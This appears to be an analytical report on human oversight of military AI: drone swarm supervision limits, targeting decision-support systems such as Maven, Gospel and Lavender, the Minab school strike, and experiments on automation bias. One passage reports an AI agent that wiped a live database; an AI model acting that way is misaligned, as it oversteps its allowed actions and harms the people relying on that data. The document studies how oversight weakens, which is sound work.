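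For one operator to supervise more machines, the operator has to give up some decisions. In the brigade that hunts supply trucks, a soldier with one drone can do all the flying. With five, software has to fly them, and the soldier steps in only when a drone finds a vehicle and requests permission to attack. If each drone sends one request every ten minutes and the soldier needs 15 seconds to judge it, five drones take up 75 seconds of every ten minutes, which is manageable. Fifty would take up 750 seconds, more than the 600 available. The brigade can add operators, let drones wait, or allow them to attack without approval, within limits that officers set before launch. The last option requires no extra operators and avoids the delay, so the brigade can end up dropping approval of each strike even if nobody objects to such approval in principle.

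### Consent and exception

Two arrangements fall between steering a machine directly and only setting its limits in advance. Under management by consent, the software waits for the operator to agree before it acts. Under management by exception, it announces what it is about to do and does it unless the operator objects in time. Under the US definitions, a drone that needs consent for its choice of targets is a semi-autonomous weapon, while one that chooses targets under management by exception is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

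Control by consent and control by exception look much alike on a quiet day. A box appears around a truck, the operator looks at it, and the drone attacks. But if the operator is too busy to respond or the radio link fails, the drone holds its fire under consent and attacks under exception. Even under consent, an operator can approve twelve attacks with one click and may have looked at only one or two of them.

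### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of machines one operator can supervise. Researchers first worked out a formula for it with ground robots, and Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, applied it to drones:

machines per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. If each drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to four others while the first flies by itself, for a total of five drones. If better software raises the neglect time to 600 seconds and the interaction time stays at 15, the operator can supervise 41.

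A drone's neglect time, or how long an operator can safely ignore it, depends on what counts as acceptable performance. A drone that only has to stay in the air may need no attention for ten minutes, while one that has to keep a moving truck in view may need help after a few seconds. The formula also gives a better result for a drone that attacks without permission, because its neglect time is longer than that of a drone that waits for permission, whether or not it attacks the right targets.

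The formula assumes that the machines need attention one after another. If ten need attention at once, for 15 seconds each, the last waits 135 seconds. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers about 3.4 kilometres in that time. Simultaneous demands are likely in war because one event, such as a jammer switching on or a convoy scattering, can affect every drone in the area.

The effect of the queue depends on the form of management. Under management by consent, the tenth drone waits more than two minutes for approval, and its truck may escape. Under management by exception, with 30 seconds to object, the operator can check at most two of the ten attacks, and the other eight go ahead unexamined.

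Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time to the formula:

machines per operator = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time includes time in the queue and time when a machine needs help but the operator has not noticed, which researchers call a loss of situation awareness. In the basic formula, the operator is also busy every second, but earlier studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite found that people perform markedly worse when they are busy more than 70 per cent of the time. The table applies each correction separately to the example, with 15 seconds of interaction time.

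| Neglect time | Basic formula | Operator busy at most 70% of the time | Average wait of 45 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 600 seconds | 41 | 28 | 11 |

### What operators did in experiments

To measure the waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences. Nine were officers or officer cadets, and none had flown drones operationally. Three people worked at each of four levels of computer support. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one requiring seven changes of plan and the other 13. At the highest level of support, the software armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed a step within 30 seconds.

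Most of the waiting came from problems that nobody had noticed. These waits averaged 264 seconds, against 35 seconds in the queue, and made up 72 per cent of all waiting time in the busier session. Counting waiting time lowered the predicted number of drones per operator by 36 to 67 per cent. The drop was smallest under management by exception, so even operators who only had to veto shots overlooked other things that needed attention.

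Operators at one of the middle levels of computer help performed worst. Their software highlighted periods when they would be busy and recommended changes to the schedule. They became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and neglected the drones. With only three people at each level, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the experiment suggests that more computer help doesn't always free attention.

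Other measurements are also far below 41. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 when the robot could plan for itself and 1.66 when it could not. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes early work in which the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight, though its own results suggest that some tasks have no such plateau. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) argues that the older formulas are overly optimistic because their variables mix the robot's capabilities with a person's behavior, and it measures the robot's part separately.

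The number of machines can also change during a mission, as drones crash or reinforcements arrive. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewers had to report its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to their accuracy, but a jump of eight lowered it. After a small reduction, people still reported a higher workload than when the number had stayed the same. If that holds in the field, losing two drones doesn't immediately free the attention an operator was giving them. However, the viewers gave no orders, and Hunt and colleagues accept that software could do most of this monitoring.

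### Launched together or working together

Drones in a swarm share information and adjust to one another, so if one is lost, another can take over its task. If each drone follows its own route to its own target, the group is a salvo, even if a hundred are in the air at once, and losing one changes nothing for the rest. Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, quotes an army officer who defines true swarms as robots "commanded as collaborative groups".

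By that test, many reported swarms are doubtful. The half-dozen Russian drones that flew to Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 transmitted no radio signals, so they could not have coordinated by radio on the way. Ukraine can send hundreds of Hornets towards one area, but no public account shows that they divide the trucks among themselves. The ten drones in the unconfirmed Chasiv Yar claim may also have searched separately.

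Many swarms divide their work by auction. The software announces a task, each drone bids an estimate of the effort required, such as its flying time, and the lowest bid wins. Suppose drone A is two minutes from building 1 and three minutes from building 2, while drone B is four minutes from building 1 and nine from building 2. If the software auctions building 1 first, A wins it and B needs nine minutes to reach building 2. If they swapped, they would reach both buildings within four minutes. Software can avoid this problem by comparing combinations of tasks, but that usually takes more messages, which jamming can interrupt.

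Some swarms divide the work without an auction. In a field test described in *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), the operator marked areas of interest on a tablet, and nobody assigned particular drones to them. Each drone kept comparing where the group had spent its time with where the operator wanted it to look, and moved to reduce the difference.

A swarm does not need a lead drone. In October 2016, American fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones over California. The drones made decisions jointly and adapted as others joined or left. According to Centrum.cz's *Sestřelit jeden nestačí. Roje dronů ukazují děsivou podobu války budoucnosti*, a person may still oversee a swarm that has no lead drone.

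### What the commander of a hundred robots sees

The fullest public record of one person directing a large swarm comes from DARPA's OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics). In its final exercise, in November 2021, two teams sent flying and driving robots to find and secure targets in a mock town at Fort Campbell, an American army base. Printed markers similar to QR codes stood for enemies, civilians and bombs, which made recognition far easier than in a real town.

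*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the system built by the team under Raytheon BBN. The commander could not see the town directly and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of it. He chose a "tactic", such as surveying a building, and the software sent nearby robots with suitable cameras. He could also choose particular robots himself, but that took longer. In Oregon State University's *One person can supervise swarm 100 robots study finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments.

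The commander could still point at a single robot to see its battery level, equipment, radio connection and current task, and he could stop it or call it back. He could also end a whole tactic or hold back the next phase of the plan. But the display could not usefully show everything, so he could hide whole classes of objects. Robots without a line of sight to the base station also lost contact periodically. Enemies appeared on his map when a robot read a marker, and a misread marker would have looked the same to him as a correct report.

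Being able to direct a single robot is useful even in a swarm. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) compared operators limited to one level of control with operators who could mix levels. The median time to finish fell from 10.6 to 7.9 minutes with mixed control. With a single level, one of the two operators had little to do and felt out of the loop.

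Adams and colleagues firmly conclude that one person can supervise about 100 robots. An algorithm estimated the commander's workload every five seconds, partly from wearable sensors, and classed 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates as overload. That amounts to about half an hour in 17 hours, which could matter a great deal if it fell during the assaults. The algorithm took the visual part of the workload from a model instead of measuring it, which is a real weakness for a job done in a headset. Only two people served as commander, and both had helped to develop the system. The trial therefore shows that an expert can direct about 100 robots on such a mission, but it is much weaker evidence that an ordinary soldier could do so after a short course.

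One operator on Northrop Grumman's team controlled 174 robots at once with a laptop and mouse, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). To start one mission, he needed only nine tactics and 14 shapes drawn on a map. But a separate commander decided what the swarm should do, an engineer monitored the robots' condition, and about ten other people handled logistics, safety and the network. Counting everyone, there were about 13 robots per person.

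The robots also did less than readers might expect from their number. Errors in sensing and position kept the ground vehicles from entering buildings, so the team mostly did reconnaissance. When hardware failed or the software could not handle a task, the operator had no useful orders to give and robots stood idle. Assignments went through one central program, and the operator could not command robots it could not reach. Heron Systems, the company that won the AlphaDogfight Trials, had tested an alternative in which robots out of contact with the operator could pick up tasks through other robots. This protects the mission from jamming, but a robot could start a task before the operator can see or cancel it.

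### Trials since OFFSET

Recent trials with published details are much smaller. The British Army spent eight weeks in 2026 testing eight collectively controlled drones with systems from two industry teams. In its announcement, Dstl called the trial a success but gave no error rates or number of operators. In June, British, American and Australian troops launched up to six drones at a time to scan chosen areas, according to Mediafax's *Noul război*. Both trials focused on reconnaissance, where dividing a task badly wastes time but doesn't kill anyone.

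American companies claim more. In June 2026, Shield AI announced that its Hivemind software had coordinated two very different aircraft in Oklahoma, its own V-BAT and the Hornet from Destinus (unrelated to Ukraine's Hornet). According to the company, the V-BAT relayed messages while the software changed routes and redistributed targets in flight without human involvement. The announcement leaves unclear whether the software could select new targets itself or only reassign targets that people had already approved. In September, Lockheed Martin demonstrated a defensive swarm that forms a barrier against attacking drones. Mediafax reported the company's claim that the barrier held when some drones briefly lost their connection. Both accounts come from the manufacturers.

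Ukraine has used small swarms in combat. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that one unit had used software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. Soldiers set the target area, and the drones worked out when each should strike. The largest claim comes from China, where state television said in January 2026 that one soldier could supervise more than 200 drones. The broadcast did not establish how often the soldier had to step in, or what the drones did under jamming.

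The Pentagon wants one person to direct mixed groups of air, land and sea machines in ordinary language. In January 2026 it opened a competition for an "orchestrator", software that turns a spoken or typed order into detailed commands for each vehicle. DIU, the Pentagon unit that works with technology companies, wants orders to state the desired effects, constraints, timing and priorities. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026) that the Pentagon announced in November the development of software to let a single operator control such a group.

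Such orders would be much faster than clicking on each drone, but they leave more to interpretation. If an officer tells twenty drones to search the eastern streets and "keep away from the hospital", the software has to turn "away" into a distance. If it chooses 50 metres and the officer meant 500, all twenty drones will fly too close. The software could show the planned boundary on a map and wait for approval before launch. That would be management by consent again, with the officer approving one plan instead of twenty flights.

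## How AI systems produce targets and options for commanders

Armed forces increasingly use decision-support systems, software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions but does not itself fire. A crewed aircraft may then carry out the strike, so the American rules for autonomous weapons mostly don't apply, no matter how much of the earlier work the software did. The commander still decides, but chooses only from the targets and options shown.

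### One warehouse, from data to approval

Suppose the brigade that hunts supply trucks now wants to find the depot they come from. Its drones have filmed trucks beside a warehouse on the edge of a town, someone mentioned a delivery in an intercepted phone call, and a satellite photographed the building last spring. Software at headquarters links the three records. People have already influenced the result by choosing where the drones fly and whose calls to intercept, because the software cannot suggest a target it has no record of.

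Someone has also chosen how old a record can be before the system drops it or marks it as stale. If one in twenty military buildings passes into civilian use each year, an entry that was correct ten years ago has about a 60 per cent chance of being correct today (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). A classifier's confidence score does not account for changes in a building's use since the picture was taken.

The software might then classify the warehouse as an ammunition store with a score of 0.70. The warehouse becomes a candidate if the designers set the threshold at 0.65, but if they set it at 0.75, the commander never learns of it. The score may also be unreliable in a new place. For example, according to ARI, an American advocacy group on AI policy, a model trained on overhead images of Houston would do badly in Russia or Germany because the landscape looks different.

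People are harder to classify than buildings because images rarely show whether someone belongs to an armed group. Software has to infer membership from phone records, contacts and movements. Before that, somebody has to decide whether to count only fighters as members or also the group's drivers, clerks and police officers.

Next, the software ranks the candidates. Here is an invented formula that shows how much depends on one number:

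score = probability that the label is right × military value − *w* × expected civilian deaths

The designers choose *w*, the weight given to civilian deaths.

| Candidate | Probability | Military value | Expected civilian deaths | Score if *w* = 0.1 | Score if *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 0.70 | 9 | 4 | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| Radar | 0.95 | 6 | 0 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Command post | 0.50 | 10 | 2 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

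Raising the weight *w* from the lower value to the higher one moves the radar ahead of the warehouse into first place. If the screen has room for only two candidates, the command post does not appear at either weight. The commander may know nothing about *w*, even though it determines which target he considers first.

To match a target, such as a warehouse, with a weapon, the system checks which aircraft are within reach, what bombs they carry and how far the fragments would fly. If its designers favoured speed, it proposes a jet that can arrive in six minutes rather than a drone that could first watch the site for an hour. This step can easily leave out alternatives to a strike, because a tool that pairs targets with weapons has no obvious place for options such as waiting a few days or asking someone who knows the town.

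Finally, the commander sees a box on a map, a label and two or three options. The interface designers have decided whether he also sees the 0.70 score, the date of the satellite photograph and the second most likely label, which might be "furniture store". He can still refuse, ask for a new picture or choose the slower option. But to have a good reason to do any of these, he needs some sign that the proposal is doubtful, and each earlier step may have removed one.

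### What Maven combines

The Pentagon's Maven Smart System is a real system with much the same steps. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017, when analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video. Engineers initially wanted only software that would alert the analysts when an object of interest appeared. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that the software worked but was not enough, because analysts still had to switch between eight disconnected screens.

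Google was the first contractor on Maven but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, later built the present platform. It takes in more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar, infrared sensors and intercepted signals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Computer vision draws yellow boxes around possible targets, while blue outlines mark friendly forces and areas where strikes are forbidden. A tool called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender then proposes which aircraft or other weapon should attack each target, and with which munition.

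This description comes from Palantir's public demonstrations, which are good evidence of what the screen looks like. We can't reliably infer from them how often a yellow box is wrong or which thresholds and rankings commanders use in a real campaign.

Maven has spread quickly. Tom's Hardware reported more than 20,000 active users in March 2026, Stanley reported over 50,000 in May, and *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported over 100,000 by September, though these counts may not all define a user in the same way. Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data analysis systems, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

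Putting everything on one screen saves analysts a great deal of time and helps them notice when two sensors disagree. It may also make some errors harder to catch. When offices keep separate databases, an outdated entry in one can conflict with a correct entry in another. When they all use the same entry, they all see the same mistake and appear to agree.

Later, language models let people question Maven in ordinary language, which opened it to far more users, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). An officer who doesn't know how to build a search can ask which air-defence units near a port have moved since yesterday. Anthropic's model Claude supplied this function, but the Pentagon was preparing to replace it after a dispute over the limits Anthropic placed on its use.

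A language model makes Maven easier to use but doesn't improve the underlying data, and its summaries can omit uncertainty. If an analyst's note reads "possible ammunition store, last confirmed in April" and the summary reads "ammunition store", the commander won't know that the identification is uncertain or when it was last confirmed.

### Agents that search without being asked

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents for targeting and battle management. An agent is software that carries out a multi-step task for a user, such as running searches and acting on the results. These agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn their findings into options for commanders "within seconds", according to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, published by the Department of War (formerly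 the Department of Defense). Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply much of the technology, and the American commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners.

The announcement promises rigorous testing and states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". That is probably accurate under the US definition, in which selection means identifying a target for engagement. In the everyday sense, though, software that narrows a hundred possible targets to three options does much of the selection.

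The agents would also take over the earlier decision about what to look for. In the warehouse example, an officer asked for depots and the software looked for them. An agent that scans all the time has to select which changes are worth a commander's attention. A commander who receives a stream of urgent strike options may spend the day on them and never ask the question he would have asked if he had been less busy.

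Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports several doubts about whether agents are ready. Vishal Sikka, a former senior executive at the software company SAP, argues that a language model can do only limited calculation for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. If a task needs more than that, the model will still give an answer, but not reliably a correct one. For example, there are about 3.6 million ways to match ten targets with ten aircraft.

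Sikka's point is strong against a model that answers directly, but weaker against an agent that can pass the matching to an ordinary program designed for that task. The agent still has to give the program the right data, and a commander can't tell from a fluent answer whether the agent used last year's data.

Illia Pashkov, founder of the AI company SINT Labs, is more impressed by agents and says he has seen them compress weeks of analysts' work into an afternoon. He worries about a confident agent with no log of its actions and no person responsible for them, and he mentions a company whose agent wiped a live database. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that governing every agent will be nearly impossible. The department's general AI platform had deployed more than 60,000 agents by May, according to Stanley, mostly for purposes far from targeting.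 The announcement of Agent Network included no test results, so the public cannot tell how reliable its options are.

### Israel's Gospel and Lavender

The most detailed allegations about software that produces targets concern Israel's war in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported them in two investigations for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (2023) drew on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community and described the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets. *‘Lavender’* (2024) drew on six intelligence officers and described a system that rates people. Nearly all of these sources were anonymous.

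Israel's military has acknowledged using the Gospel. It says the system extracts intelligence automatically and gives a recommendation to a human researcher, with the aim that the researcher and the system fully agree. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said Israel used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza in a year, and that the new system produced 100 in a day during the 2021 war. He said the military attacked about half of them.

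One of Abraham's sources said that staff worked from a checklist, had no time to look deeply into a target, and believed their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. Israel reported striking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day, but has not said how many the Gospel recommended.

According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It learned from data on known members and looked for people with similar features, such as being in a messaging group with a known militant or changing phones often. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people. One source stressed that this number changed with the definition of a Hamas operative, and that a broader definition brought in police officers and civil defence workers.

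Officers said that some two weeks into the war, the military checked a sample of several hundred marked people, judged about 90 per cent of them to be correct, and then approved wide use of the lists. Applied to 37,000 names, the alleged error rate of about 10 per cent would mean roughly 3,700 people marked in error, though the military did not attack everyone on the list. The rate holds only for the threshold the military used at the time of the check. If it later lowered the threshold to get more names, the added people had weaker scores, and a larger share of them were probably errors.

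One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack, mostly to make sure that the target was a man. At that pace, a single reviewer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. What the officer checks matters more than how long he takes. Checking that targets are men catches women whom the software marked by mistake, but even an hour-long check of this kind would not spare a male civil defence worker or a man who has inherited a militant's phone.

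The Israeli military rejected much of this account. In its reply to the 2024 reports, it said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described the system in question as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It also said that its rules require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful, and that the database is not a list of people it may attack.

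Both sides agree that analysts used a computer system that combined intelligence on individuals. They disagree about whether it scored people, whether officers treated its output almost as an order, and how long they spent on each name. On scoring, the evidence favours Abraham. His article quotes an early 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre explained how his team compared people with known militants, ranked the results and set a threshold. The speaker also stressed that people made the final decision.

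That lecture took place before the war, so it cannot confirm the error rate or the 20-second figure. Both come from a few officers describing their own units, and no outsider has examined the lists or the review records. Several officers told similar stories, so their accounts are hard to dismiss as one person's grievance, but practice may have varied between units and over time.

### The campaign against Iran

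The United States began its campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The think tank CSIS estimated that the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, Newsmax reports. By mid-May, Stanley put the total at "upwards of 13,000". At the CSIS pace, 13,000 targets would take 26 to 43 days, so the figures are reasonably consistent.

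The Pentagon has confirmed that AI-enabled systems played a large part in these strikes. Stanley testified that Maven and a related data platform had "enabled" them and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". ARI cites press reports that Claude was used in Maven during the campaign.

How much difference the software made is much less certain. Stanley's statement also credits it with cutting the time to synchronise targeting across the region "from weeks to hours". Both claims can be true if they refer to different steps, but he does not say which step now takes seconds. Staff may have gained time to examine each possible target if only the search takes seconds, but they have lost nearly all of that time if the whole process from detection to approval does.

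Stanley was also asking Congress to fund the technology he was praising. He did not say how many strikes hit wrong targets or compare the campaign with one run without Maven. The opening day in particular is weak evidence that the software was fast, since a military that plans to start a war can prepare its first thousand targets in advance.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon's investigation began in March. In October, officials said privately that it had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon officially maintained that it was ongoing and had not released a report.

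The public therefore knows the investigators' findings only through officials who spoke to journalists. In early March, reports of preliminary findings attributed the strike to outdated targeting information, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. Bloomberg later reported that the investigators had identified flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI as contributing factors.

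Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* explains the third factor officials cited. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The site had once been part of a military compound but had since been walled off and was openly operating as a school. Officials also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and the order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise the targets.

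According to reports, the investigators found that AI played a limited part in the disaster, in that people trusted the software to catch an error in the intelligence. They are not reported to have found that Maven chose the school or that a classifier mistook it for a barracks. The same error can happen without AI. In 1999 an American bomber destroyed part of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the target planners had used outdated maps and databases.

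Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. This is compatible with what the officials said, since the staff may have relied on Maven for a check it was not built to perform. After the attack became known, Palantir developed tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, which suggests that such a check had been missing or too weak.

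### Whether people have time to decide

According to a Pentagon statement in a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV, a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The time available partly determines whether that person does more than confirm the software's proposal.

Two figures for Maven suggest that people have very little time to check each proposal. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who led the Pentagon's agency for satellite imagery and mapping, said that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Tom's Hardware also reports that with Maven, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. The table combines these figures, although they do not come from the same operation. It assumes that 20 people are on duty day and night and only check proposals.

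| Flow of proposals | Staff time for each |
|---|---|
| 1,000 an hour (Maven's claimed capacity) | 72 seconds |
| 1,000 a day (first day in Iran) | 29 minutes |
| 500 a day (upper estimate after three weeks) | 58 minutes |
| 300 a day (lower estimate after three weeks) | 96 minutes |

At Maven's full claimed capacity, a cell of 20 people could only glance at each recommendation, while a cell of 2,000 would have two hours for each. The pace of strikes in Iran was far below that capacity. It would have given 20 reviewers about half an hour per strike, which is enough time to pull up a recent satellite image and look for a playground. The number of strikes alone therefore doesn't show that people approved them blindly. Central Command may have had many more than 20 reviewers, but it may also have had to review several proposals for every target it struck.

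The commander at the top has less time than the staff. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, without sleep, so one person could not have examined them all. The commander would have had to approve lists or delegate, and either way would have relied on other people's checks. ARI doubts that analysts can really assess AI recommendations and intervene in them under such conditions.

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. The 20 seconds that the Israeli officer described is four times that minimum. A minimum time may prevent the most rushed decisions, but it does not ensure that people look at the right evidence. The experiments in the next section suggest that people often accept machine advice even when they could question it.

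Minab suggests the same weakness. Another half hour would have helped only if someone had used it to compare the target file with a source without the same error, such as a new image or a public map. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation might help, for example by checking each target against Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. That seems right, as long as someone is clearly responsible for acting on the warning.

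Armies could test whether their reviewers exercise judgment by counting how many proposals they reject. If 100 of every 1,000 proposals are wrong and reviewers reject only ten, at least 90 errors get through. A better test is to insert false targets among the proposals during exercises, such as a school labelled as a barracks, and see how many the staff catch. Neither the Pentagon nor the Israeli military appears to have published such figures for Maven, the Gospel or Lavender.

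## How AI advice changes the decisions people make

An army can truthfully say that a person approved every strike even if that person caught few of the errors. Suppose an officer reviews 100 recommended targets, of which 10 are wrong. If he catches 80 per cent of the errors, two wrong targets get through. If he catches 5 per cent, 9.5 get through on average, nearly as many as if nobody had checked.

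Reviewers can also reject good recommendations. This error matters most in air defence, where a reviewer may reject a warning about a real missile. The table also includes this error for three hypothetical reviewers.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Wrong targets approved | Correct targets rejected | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 2 | 9 of 90 | 2.4% |
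| Hurried | 5% | 9.5 | 0.9 of 90 | 9.6% |
| Distrustful | 90% | 1 | 45 of 90 | 2.2% |

The distrustful reviewer approves one wrong target fewer than the careful one but gives up 36 more correct ones.

How many errors a reviewer catches depends partly on how accurate the software is. Suppose the software picks ten wrong targets in every 100 and an officer catches eight of them, so two get through. Engineers then cut the errors to four in 100, but the officer, who now rarely sees one, relaxes and catches only 30 per cent of them. On average, 2.8 wrong targets now get through. Some research suggests this could happen. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people over-relied significantly more on automation that was constantly accurate than on automation whose accuracy varied.

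### How advice affects a person's judgement

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An officer makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, such as approving a strike on a school that the software has labeled a barracks. The officer makes an error of omission by missing something because the software didn't flag it, such as a rocket launcher with no box around it on the screen.

In a 1999 study, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both errors among students doing a simulated flight task. Some students had a computer that monitored the instruments and warned them of problems, while others had only the instruments. Students with the computer noticed 59 per cent of the problems it failed to warn them about, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, the students using it followed the instruction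 roughly two times in three, even though the instruments, which were always right, contradicted it.

Anchoring is the tendency to favour the first answer a person hears. *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which participants had to pick out a terrorist from a group of people. Nobody chose person C without advice, but 35 per cent did after hearing that AI had identified C, more than chose anyone else. All of them said they had trusted the AI, so the experiment can't separate anchoring from trust.

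People who think for themselves may still move towards the machine's answer. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports that people tend to average their own estimate with the machine's. If an officer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a building is a barracks and the software's estimate is 80 per cent, he will tend to settle on 50. That is sensible if both estimates are equally reliable, but not if the software's is based on a ten-year-old photograph.

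Loss of vigilance has less to do with any single answer than with how the automation performs over time. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people carried out flying tasks by hand while automation watched the engine gauges for them. They noticed about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82 per cent when its reliability kept changing. The difference disappeared when watching the gauges was their only task, which suggests that reviewers with other work to do are more likely to lose vigilance.

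People can also lose the skills they need to take over from an automated system. In 2009, ice on Air France Flight 447 caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot switched off, and the crew stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, attribute the crash to both human error and poor design. They also describe a concern that pilots had become too dependent on automation.

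People who work with faulty software may even learn its mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI on a classification task kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. Their errors did not decline as they continued without it, so soldiers may keep making some of the mistakes of faulty targeting software for a while after their army switches it off.

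The opposite error is algorithm aversion, or rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. The usual military example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's AEGIS combat system correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a descending military aircraft.

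Kahn and her co-authors (2026) say the crew rejected the system's output, but the 2024 report says only that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. If the crew misread the display, distrust of machines was not the cause. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) instead traces this accident and others to the way the military buys and develops software.

### Experiments on identifying targets

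Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice labeled as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

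Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 19 per cent for people least familiar with AI, 29 per cent for those moderately familiar and 22 per cent for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to over-rely on it, because they know too little to see its limits. People who had identified every aircraft correctly in practice changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for people who had got them all wrong.

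Some of the advice was right, so how often people changed their answers is less useful to know than how often a change was an improvement. Among people who had done badly in practice, about half of the changes were improvements for those with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. These are averages, and the main statistical models explain no more than about 2 per cent of the variation in whether people changed their answers, so an army could not pick good reviewers by asking how familiar they are with AI.

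In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a picture guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the survey group an estimated 18.2 per cent.

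The two groups also differed in skill. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, but the gap remains after the estimates account for practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, in about 45 per cent of trials. That finding looks doubtful. The paper says that it counted trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But it counts 516 trials for the cadets, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice at all:

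236 cadets × 5 rounds × 0.44 with AI advice ≈ 519

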